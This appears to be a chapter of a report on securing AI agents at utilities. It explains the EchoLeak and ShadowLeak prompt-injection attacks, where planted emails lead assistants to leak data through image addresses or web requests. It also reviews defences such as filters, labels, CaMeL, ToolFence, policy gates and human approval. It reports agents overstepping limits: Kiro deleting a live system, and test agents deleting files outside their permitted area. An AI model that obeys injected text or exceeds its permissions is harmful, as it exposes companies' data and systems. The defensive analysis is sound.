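The deletions at AWS and PocketOS were accidents, but an outsider can also misdirect an AI system on purpose. For an office assistant, an email may be enough. In June 2025, the start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could use prompt injection in a single incoming message to leak a company's internal data.

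### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

SQL injection, an older attack, has a similar cause. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type their own command and the database will run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value.

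Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and documents as a single text and predict what comes next from all of it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Training can make a model more likely to follow its owner than a quoted document, but unusual wording can defeat this tendency.

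A blanket rule to ignore instructions in documents would not work either, because office work often requires following them. For example, the water company's agent is supposed to copy the isolation instructions from the maintenance manual.

The planted text can arrive in almost any form. Microsoft (2025) mentions email, web pages, shared documents, images, and data that a tool returns. An attacker can hide the text from people, for instance with non-printing characters, but a plain text file works too.

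David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. With a language model, they can make confusion less likely and less damaging, but David C doubts that they will ever eliminate it.

### How EchoLeak moved data out

Copilot, like Neutron at Diablo Canyon, uses retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for material relevant to a question and gives what it finds to the model.

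The attack could begin with an email from any outside address. It sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it along with internal files. The email's text led the model to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of an image in the answer. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and that request carried the information to the attacker's server.

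Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee had to use Copilot but didn't have to open the email or follow a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also started with an email but leaked data only if the employee clicked on a link. Microsoft fixed that earlier flaw in July 2024.

Microsoft had several safeguards against such an attack, and EchoLeak bypassed them all. A classifier screened incoming text for injections but missed the email because the researchers had worded it as a request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed some link formats. The browser page accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that fetched content from elsewhere, so it relayed the data. Copilot normally names its sources, but the email's text kept it from doing so.

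The flaw also shows that systems that only read can still leak data, since Copilot could not send email on its own. A worker at Diablo Canyon can check a summary against the original before acting on it, but with EchoLeak the data left as soon as the answer appeared, before anyone could check it.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists both scores, which differ because only Microsoft assumed that the harm could extend beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data. Under both ratings, the attack is easy to carry out and the possible loss of confidential data is serious.

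No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports Microsoft's statement that its customers were unaffected, and CISA's entry in the vulnerability record lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders must rely on Microsoft's word for much of this, because a victim's own network logs would probably have shown only a browser loading an image from a Microsoft address.

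Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to repair it in April, discovered related problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a flaw, partly because Microsoft's teams had to learn about a new kind of problem. Customers didn't have to install anything to get the fix, but Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before then.

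*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use. "Demonstrated" would be more accurate, since the only known attackers were the researchers who reported it. Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so they inferred which defences would have stopped it without testing them.

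ChatGPT's research agent had the same weakness as Copilot when a user connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this flaw, called ShadowLeak. A crafted email could lead the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and then leak the data by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from the agent's own servers, so the user's company might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Like EchoLeak, it has no known victims.

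### What an assistant could leak from a utility

According to the developer Simon Willison (2025), a system is exposed to these attacks when it combines access to private data, contact with malicious text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An office assistant at a utility can easily have all three.

An assistant like Copilot normally has the same access to private data as the employee using it. A billing clerk's assistant might find customer records. An engineer's might find a network diagram that shows which machine in the buffer zone connects to the control system, or an asset list with the software version of every controller, which an attacker could compare with published flaws. A planner's might find the outage plan, which shows the week when the reservoir depends on a single pump.

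Many outsiders can send text to such an assistant. Suppliers, contractors, job applicants, landowners and customers write to a water company, and some share documents or send calendar invitations. A criminal can also write from a supplier's hacked account. At California's grid operator, Genie reads free-form notes that other companies write in their outage requests. Neutron seems less exposed. It runs on PG&E's premises and searches the plant's own documents and a regulator's records, so a stranger has fewer ways to get text in or data out.

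EchoLeak could leak only what was in the model's context, such as the chat history and the files Copilot had fetched to answer the question. If the planner asked when pump 3 would be out of service, the outage plan would be at risk, but probably not the network diagram. An attacker who wanted the diagram would need an employee to ask about the network while the planted email was in the mailbox.

To stop a pump, an attacker with a leaked diagram would still have to get into the business network, cross the buffer zone and know how to operate the equipment. The diagram mainly saves time on the first two steps. But such data stays useful to attackers for a long time, and Microsoft's repair can't undo any leak that happened before it.

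### How the system prompt changes an email agent

A company can't rewrite Copilot's filters, but if it builds its own agent, it can usually write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), the independent researcher Ron Litvak measured how much the prompt's wording affects an agent that handles email. The test used ordinary phishing emails, which try to trick a person into opening a harmful link, and did not include instructions aimed at a model.

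Litvak tested 11 models that a company might afford to run on all its email, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model judged the same 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under each of 10 system prompts that Litvak wrote, for a total of 220,000 judgements. The model decided, without human review, whether to proceed with the email's link or block it. The phishing emails contained real malicious links from public lists, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around them.

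Six of the prompts ranged from cautious to permissive. Averaged over the 11 models, Litvak's results were:

| System prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instruction | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

None of the six prompts would be acceptable in a maintenance inbox. The most cautious one blocked more than half of the genuine mail, and the efficiency prompt, which describes an executive assistant mainly concerned with avoiding delays, let most of the phishing through. GPT-4o-mini let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of the phishing, depending on the prompt. A company that chose a model for its security record could lose most of the benefit by writing a prompt that emphasizes speed.

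Litvak then tried a more specific rule, checking whether the link leads to the same domain as the sender's address. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. On the 73 phishing emails that used this method, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell to 30.1%.

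The rule made the models worse at catching matching-domain emails. The 11 models caught 43.1% of these emails overall with the rule and 81.2% with a minimal prompt that had no rule. Litvak ran an automated keyword search on the 281 longer explanations that models gave for letting these emails through and found that 98% were consistent with the rule. In one, the model noted a suspicious link but approved the email because the domains matched.

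The low rate of false alarms also depended on the test emails. The sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate ones, but real suppliers often share manuals through file-hosting sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

A revised prompt let the models block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the matching-domain phishing and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6% but blocked 51.9% of legitimate mail. A prompt that works well on one model may be unusable on another, so a utility would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

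Litvak argues that prompts alone can only protect an email agent to a point, because a model can't tell from an email's text how old a domain is or whether the sender is a real business partner. The argument is sound, but the final experiment adds little to it. Litvak reran ten emails that had already got past three models with the revised prompt, and most got through again, which was very likely given how they were chosen. Most of the models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones would do. The stronger result is that a fixed rule in a prompt can seem to work very well until an attacker learns the rule.

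### Filters, labels and trained priorities

Developers of defences against prompt injection face the same difficulty. The simplest defence is a filter. Before a document reaches the main model, a classifier trained on known attacks estimates how likely it is to contain an injection, and the software blocks the document or raises an alert if the score is too high. Microsoft sells such a classifier as Prompt Shields.

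The strongest objection to filters is that a malicious email can look like a request from one person to another, as EchoLeak's did. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate emails. For example, a supplier might write "please isolate the pump before fitting the seal", which is an instruction the water company wants its planner to read.

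Labels mark a document as data without removing it. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts random markers around the outside text, inserts a special character between its words or converts the text into a simple code. The system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in marked text. In a related approach, called an instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to give the company's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over any in a document. Both methods make attacks harder, but the model still processes the label and the attack as text and may follow the attacker's instructions.

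Attackers who study a defence do much better against it than its developers' tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Combining several checks can still reduce the damage. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to inspect users' messages, tool results and risky actions, along with fixed rules about which agents may contact each other. The system then allows the step, blocks it, asks the agent to reconsider or asks the user. Across six benchmarks, it reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the agent's model, with no clear loss of usefulness on harmless tasks.

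That is a large improvement, but if half of all attacks succeeded before, between 7% and 14% would still succeed. A filter with that failure rate is useful against spam, because each missed message does little harm, but it would mostly just delay a criminal who can keep sending new versions of an email until one extracts the network diagram. A utility could use the delay to detect the attack, because failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

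### Keeping email text from choosing actions

Microsoft calls filters and labels probabilistic defences because they make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model generates. A company can get such a guarantee by removing one of Willison's three ingredients. For example, if the browser never loads outside images, an attacker cannot use image requests to send data out. EchoLeak relied on an exception in this kind of block, so the guarantee covers only the routes that the developers know about.

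Other designs limit what outside text can influence. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In their plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside text. If an employee asks the agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to the crew leader, the plan is to read the email and then write to the crew leader. A hidden instruction in the email to forward drawings to a stranger fails because the plan has no such step.

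The email can still change what the crew leader receives, because the model that writes the message has read the email. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools but never reads outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds the delivery date, ordinary software stores the date under a label such as "date 1", and the privileged model uses the label without seeing the date.

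CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. The privileged model writes the plan as a short computer program, and a separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs it. When the quarantined model extracts the delivery date, the interpreter tags it with its source and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that people have written in code. If the program were about to email a supplier text from a staff-only network diagram, the interpreter would stop the call, whatever the supplier's email said.

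*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves with machine-checked examples that the tags matter. In one example, an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply. Without tags, the agent sends the reply as planned, but with tags the reply is blocked. An attacker who can see the blocked request and its contents may still learn something about the notes. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is safe, so a utility should keep detailed error messages away from outsiders.

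A design like CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak only if its rules covered what appears on the employee's screen. The quarantined model could still have produced an answer containing an image address, so the interpreter would have needed a rule that treats displaying an outside image as a way of sending data. Few people would have thought to write such a rule before 2025.

### What these designs cost

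*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises tests in which CaMeL gave much better protection than labels or a simple restriction on tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the data contains injections. However, the paper also describes how an injection in a database can cross from one agent to another. CaMeL's protection relies on the plan coming from a trusted request. If a second agent accepts the first agent's output as a trusted request, the injection can influence the second agent's plan.

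Fixed plans also fail when the right step depends on what an email contains. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a website that emails a one-time code and asks the user to enter it on another page. An agent that could never act on outside instructions couldn't log in. The water company's agent would have a similar problem if a supplier replied that the bearing was out of stock and asked the planner to choose between two substitutes.

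ToolFence is designed to keep this flexibility. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions, including which tools the agent may use, for which recipients and how often. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether the request justifies it.

In AgentDojo tests with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by 2 percentage points. In a sample of timed runs, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without protection, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. A slowdown may be tolerable for a work order due in a few days, but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

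The objection to ToolFence is that it again relies on a model's judgement. The reviewing model has to judge a step that the agent may have proposed because of a malicious email, and an attacker could try to make that step look necessary. A score of zero on a benchmark's prepared attacks doesn't show how often an attacker who had studied the system would succeed.

Even a perfect version of these designs can't guarantee that the delivery date is correct. If the email gives a false date, in hidden or visible text, the agent will pass it on through permitted steps. A supplier could already lie about a date without the agent, so the agent adds little risk for this job. The risk is greater when a stranger's text can change an answer that staff believe comes from the company's own files, such as which valve isolates pump 3.

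Reddy and Gujral recommend that assistants answer from internal sources unless the employee asks for outside material. With this default, EchoLeak's email would not have reached the model alongside the internal files. The planner would have to take an extra step whenever a question involved a supplier, and the default wouldn't help if someone had already copied the supplier's text into an internal report.

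David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text is limited to that person's privileges. Applied literally, the rule would stop the water company's agent from looking up pump 3 after reading an outside email, because the sender couldn't look it up. The company could instead have one agent turn outside emails into a form with fixed fields, such as a part number and a date, and give only the form to the agent that can search the asset register. A hidden instruction wouldn't fit in a date field, but the form would also leave out useful details, such as a supplier's warning that the new bearing needs a different grease, so someone would still have to read the email.

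## Two designs that keep AI agents from making privileged changes alone

An agent can make a harmful change even if nobody has planted an instruction in its email, as Kiro did when it deleted a live system at AWS. Two designs published in 2026 therefore check the action itself, just before it takes effect. Both cover privileged changes, such as deleting protected files or restarting a server, which require special permissions.

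Both designs rely on separation of duties, an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The model proposes a change, a policy engine decides whether to allow it, and a separate program carries it out. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built one of these designs and attacked it on a single Windows computer. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe the other, which has run for eight months at "a major cloud provider", evidently Microsoft, where all six of them work.

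### Why the model should not decide

Telling the model in its system prompt to get approval before doing anything dangerous would be simpler, but when Jing tested this with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, the models still permitted most dangerous actions. Each model judged 150 proposed actions five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise a dangerous action.

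Those rates understate how safe the models would be with an attentive reviewer. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. By this count, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous action, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls.

The models' inconsistency doesn't depend on that assumption. Even with the randomness setting at zero, all five of a model's answers to the same case matched only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A utility can't test an access rule in advance if the same request may get a different answer later.

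A policy engine is ordinary software that compares a request with written rules. It gives the same answer whenever the request, the rules and the recorded circumstances are the same, and no wording in an email can make it grant an exception. ASD's ACSC recommends checking every request at a central decision point of this kind, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at start-up. But the engine is limited to what its rules and data describe, so it can establish that an agent is allowed to restart a server, not that restarting it is the right thing to do.

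### A file deletion under Jing's design

Jing's design has four roles: a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. Suppose an agent at the water company tries to delete last year's meter exports to free up space on a file server. The agent is the planner, and the gate treats its requests as untrusted, whichever model the agent runs on.

The agent submits a structured intent, a form containing an operation from a fixed list, the file's full path and any other details the operation needs. The design also accepts typed commands, but these are harder to check because Windows lets a command refer to the same file in many ways, such as by a shortened folder name or a path built from variables. A rule that looks for a forbidden name will therefore miss some of them.

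The gate applies its 17 rules and returns one of three results. "Allow" lets the action proceed automatically. "Deny" stops it unless someone explicitly overrides the decision. "Ask" requires a person to approve the action on the spot, and if nobody responds in time, the gate refuses it.

In this case the answer is "ask", and an administrator approves the deletion. The approval works only once and covers only the exact script that the gate examined. The gate records the script's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The executor, which holds the necessary privileges, recalculates the hash before running the script and then marks the approval as used. If the agent had substituted a different folder after the approval, the hashes wouldn't match and the executor wouldn't run the script.

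The decision, the execution and the result all go into a ledger to which programs can only add entries. The auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. An operating-system sandbox restricts where the agent's programs can write. It is supposed to stop the agent from altering the gate, rewriting the rules or erasing ledger entries.

### What got past the gate and the sandbox

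Jing tested eight versions on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. The attack rates below cover the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 100% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
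| Full design without the sandbox | 30.8% | 100% |
| Full design with the sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

An operator that installed the gate without the sandbox would still let through almost a third of these attacks. The figures are based on the assumption that the agent approves its own "ask" requests, so a careful human reviewer could lower them.

The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation, in which a program predicted what the sandbox would block. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that provided a usable test (7.6%) took effect. The close match is misleading, because none of those five were among the attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed. In one of them, the agent deleted a file on a different drive, outside its permitted area, and the sandbox did not block it. A utility that kept its backups on a second drive could have the same gap without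 knowing it.

The executor's hash check raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing added it after an early version ran a script that had changed since its approval, and the script deleted a decoy file. Another early version let an agent use the same approval twice. The tests uncovered four such defects, none of which Jing had found by reviewing the design. Some weaknesses remained, since the system refused to act in only 87.5% of the fault cases.

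The sandbox caused all the lost work. Six of the 54 ordinary tasks failed because the sandbox blocked changes in places where the gate allowed them. An operator could probably recover most of these tasks by making the two sets of limits match.

The ledger caused delays of its own. Finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds when the ledger held 50,000 entries, which Jing estimates would take a month or two to accumulate at a few hundred decisions a day. A better search method cut the time to less than one millisecond. When eight programs wrote to the ledger at once, it lost 31% of the entries. Making the programs take turns prevented the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The longest test lasted a day, so the results provide little evidence of how well the rules would work as a company's staff and systems changed.

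### A network repair at Microsoft

The Microsoft design has had much more use. Suppose a router in a data centre starts dropping traffic and an engineer asks an agent to investigate. The agent's request to read the router's settings carries a compound identity made up of the engineer's login, the agent's own identity and the context, such as the incident number. The agent gets only the access that all three permit.

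If the engineer may change the router but the agent's role permits only reading, the agent can only read. Kiro had its operator's permissions and no separate limit of its own. Checking both the user's and the agent's permissions also keeps a junior employee from using a powerful agent as a confused deputy, to do things the employee isn't allowed to do. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, though, because the employee in that attack was entitled to read the files that leaked.

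US standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is collecting comments on a possible project, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

Microsoft's policy engine checks the request at five levels:

- whether the requester belongs to a permitted group
- whether this agent may use this tool
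- whether it may use this function, such as reading settings but not changing them
- whether the details are acceptable, such as the name of the data centre
- whether the circumstances fit, for example an active incident involving no more than ten devices

A refusal at any level ends the request. Malik and colleagues found the check on details especially important, because an agent with unlimited permission to look up devices could map the entire network.

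The agent now finds a wrong setting on the router. It can't correct the setting itself, so it hands the job to a playbook, which has its own identity and permission to make that kind of change. Engineers can test and approve a playbook's steps before anyone uses it, which they can't do with an agent because it works out its steps only after it gets the job. The log links the agent's actions to both the agent and the engineer who delegated the work.

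Some riskier changes require temporary access that expires within eight hours, and the most sensitive require several people to approve a single operation. An agent can't start that approval process, so a person has to decide that the change is worth proposing.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes software that records how engineers resolve incidents and looks for recurring steps to turn into playbooks. Each playbook includes the conditions for starting it and the checks to make along the way, and the developers test it against past incidents. Before a repair, the system estimates which services a failed repair would disrupt. Afterwards, it checks the device's health and restores the old settings if the repair has failed.

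Malik also describes continuously updating the playbooks based on the agents' results. Unless an engineer reviews every new version, these updates would undermine the main reason to trust a playbook more than an agent.

### Eight months without an unauthorised change

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes over eight months in which the system governed more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. It detected 47 attempts by agents to exceed their permissions and blocked them all. A permission check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the system refused 0.3% of legitimate operations.

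This is good evidence that a large organisation can run such controls without slowing its agents much. It is weaker evidence of security, because nobody tested the controls with planted attacks. The 47 blocked attempts may have included few or no attacks, since the agents regularly tried to use tools they wrongly inferred they could use. If an agent sent a playbook to the wrong router, the change would count as authorised as long as the rules permitted it.

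The agents also have more freedom than the paper's summary suggests. Malik and colleagues call them read-only, but the full list of permissions lets them write to monitoring systems and to corporate and software-development tools, subject to each tool's rules. The ban on direct changes covers the core platform and network devices. A utility that copied this design would protect its routers well, but an agent might still be able to alter work orders and purchasing records directly.

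The system takes effort to maintain. At first a central team managed the rules, and a change took a median of 5.3 days. In the fourth month, each tool's own team took over its rules, with a colleague reviewing every change, and the median fell to 0.8 days. Conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Some of this improvement may have come from experience, which can't be ruled out because no comparable group kept the old arrangement. A small water company would find the approach harder to copy, because each team needs people who know enough about security to write sound rules.

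### Three ways to restart a faulty server

The water company runs its work-order system on two servers, so one can take over if the other fails. At 2 a.m., server 2 stops responding. An agent reads the alerts and correctly concludes that a restart would help, but it misreads a log and chooses server 1, the only one still working. Meanwhile, a night crew is repairing a burst main and needs to check the system to see which valves are closed.

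With standing permissions, the agent uses an administrator account that can restart any server at any time. It restarts server 1, and the crew loses access for several minutes.

With per-action permission, the agent submits a request to restart server 1. ASD's ACSC lists system resets among the actions that call for human approval, so the company has set the rule to "ask", and the on-call engineer's phone rings. If the engineer sleeps through it, no server restarts, and server 2 stays down until someone notices. If the engineer wakes up and sees only "Restart server 1?", the request looks reasonable, so the engineer approves it and the wrong server restarts. Still, the approval is single-use, so the agent can't use it to restart other servers.

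With playbook delegation, the agent can read both servers' status but can't restart either. It requests the restart playbook for server 1. The playbook first checks whether that server is failing and whether the other one can carry the load. Server 1 is healthy, so the playbook stops and reports the mismatch. When the agent tries again with server 2, the playbook restarts that server, runs a test query and alerts the engineer if the query fails.

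The playbook prevents the mistake only because someone thought to include the health check. It would also help little if server 2 had a full disk, since the disk would still be full after the restart. An unfamiliar problem needs either a new playbook or a person.

Microsoft's version would also be difficult to use at 2 a.m., because the compound identity requires the person who delegated the work to have an active session. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this causes trouble outside working hours. The water company could let its ordinary monitoring software start the playbook, without an agent, when a server stops responding. The agent would then be more useful for faults that require reading the logs.

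The company can also combine the last two arrangements by requiring approval each time the agent starts a playbook, then relaxing that requirement as the agent's record improves. Malik describes a scale on which an agent progresses from giving advice, to acting with prior approval, to acting with later review, to acting independently. An agent moves up after sustained good results and drops back automatically if failures become too frequent. Malik reports that, for well-understood faults, agents resolved more than 90% of incidents without help and fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, but does not give the total number of incidents. An unnecessary restart matters much more at a company with two servers than in a data centre with many spares.

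### When a person's approval adds protection

Both designs send some decisions to people, and recent studies suggest that people are poor at routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that repeatedly asked for permission. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

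Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because it was making the automated check the default in its product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and a utility engineer would probably take more care with a live server. The gap is still very large, since the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

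Fatigue explains some of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. But people also approve too much when they have made only a few decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Participants who ruled on all 18 of its actions approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Many of these actions were minor and looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so the approval rate would probably be lower for plainly harmful ones.

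Another group in the experiment wrote standing rules in advance, which could have settled many decisions. But they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions referred to them. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so the comparison is less certain. Still, a utility that sets most of its policy engine's rules to "ask" is leaving those decisions to be made when staff are busy.

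Reviewers do better when they can see what an action will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

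In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones when shown a conventional prompt, and 32.5% when shown the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. A third display used the same facts but stated their combined consequence, for instance that the file contained raw invoice rows, and the approval rate fell to 24.2%. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The extra information increased the time per decision from 16 seconds to more than 30, and people also rejected slightly more legitimate requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than an engineer who might see one bad request a year.

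Poor prompts also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do.

Sending every request to a person can therefore be less safe than sending only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who reads 50 requests reliably and then tires. When the reviewer received every request, 39% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 22% when software forwarded only the riskiest 72% of requests. In a related simulation, an attacker hid one malicious request among 50 harmless ones and succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent most routine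 actions for review. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so these percentages are not estimates for real people.

Less frequent review also has a drawback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system erodes the skills that supervision requires, especially for rare events. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that these skills can decline unnoticed long before any failure gets through. An engineer who hasn't restarted a server by hand in two years may not recognise a bad request to restart one, however few requests arrive.

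People are most useful for decisions that depend on something the software doesn't know. Hossain and colleagues found that an automated monitor could handle most clear violations alone. With the monitor, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52. But when the monitor had incomplete records and blocked every unclear case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending the unclear cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

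At the water company, the policy engine could refuse any restart of the only working server and allow a tested playbook to restart a failed server that has a healthy partner. The engineer would get an alert only when the records conflict or no playbook fits, and the alert would show which crews are using the system and whether the company can undo the change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. To find out whether its engineers read these alerts, the company could occasionally send a harmless fake request to restart the wrong server and count how many engineers refuse.

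## Checking that outputs stay within expected bounds: three power-grid experiments

A policy engine can establish that an agent has permission to create a work order, but it takes an output check to catch an order that names the wrong valve. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC devote one sentence to such checks for AI agents, noting that error-checking can prevent problems and keep an agent's outputs "within the expected bounds". Most of their other advice on bounds concerns OT, so an operator has to work out how to apply the sentence to a work order or an invoice.

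In practice, someone who knows the work has to set the bounds, and the company has to decide in advance what happens to an output that falls outside them.

The company also needs to know how often the check is wrong. The agencies advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of real problems. Suppose the water company's agent writes 1,000 work orders, 10 of which contain a serious mistake. A check that catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of good orders will flag 9 bad orders and about 50 good ones. About five in six alerts will then be false, and a planner will probably start to skim them.

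### Six kinds of check

The order to replace the bearing in pump 3 can go wrong in many ways, and different checks catch different mistakes.

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The field for hours contains "about a week" | The field contains the wrong number |
| Range | The job takes minus 5 hours | The job takes 400 hours, and the limit is 1,000 |
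| Consistency between fields | The part doesn't fit the pump, according to the register | The register lists the wrong part |
| Statistical control limits | The job takes 400 hours, and such jobs usually take about 40 | The estimate is 55 hours, and the job needs 25 |
| Simulation of consequences | Switching off the pump would empty the reservoir | The pump's absence has an effect that the simulation leaves out |
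| Review by a second model | A technician's note warns that the valve has seized | Both models misread the note |

Format and range checks are a few lines of ordinary code and take almost no time. A consistency check compares fields with one another or with company records, for example to confirm that the valve is on the same pipe as the pump. One such check, a date comparison, would have caught the wrong return date in an outage request to California's grid operator.

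The checks lower in the table can catch errors that the simpler ones can't, but they need more information, any of which may be wrong. Review by a second model covers the widest variety of errors but is the least predictable. A company would normally run the simple checks first, so that the slower ones run only on outputs that pass.

### A control limit for repair times

In an example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, statistical process control picks out unusual predictions from a maintenance system that forecasts equipment downtime. The method compares new values with the normal variation in past ones. The water company could apply it to the hours its agent writes on work orders.

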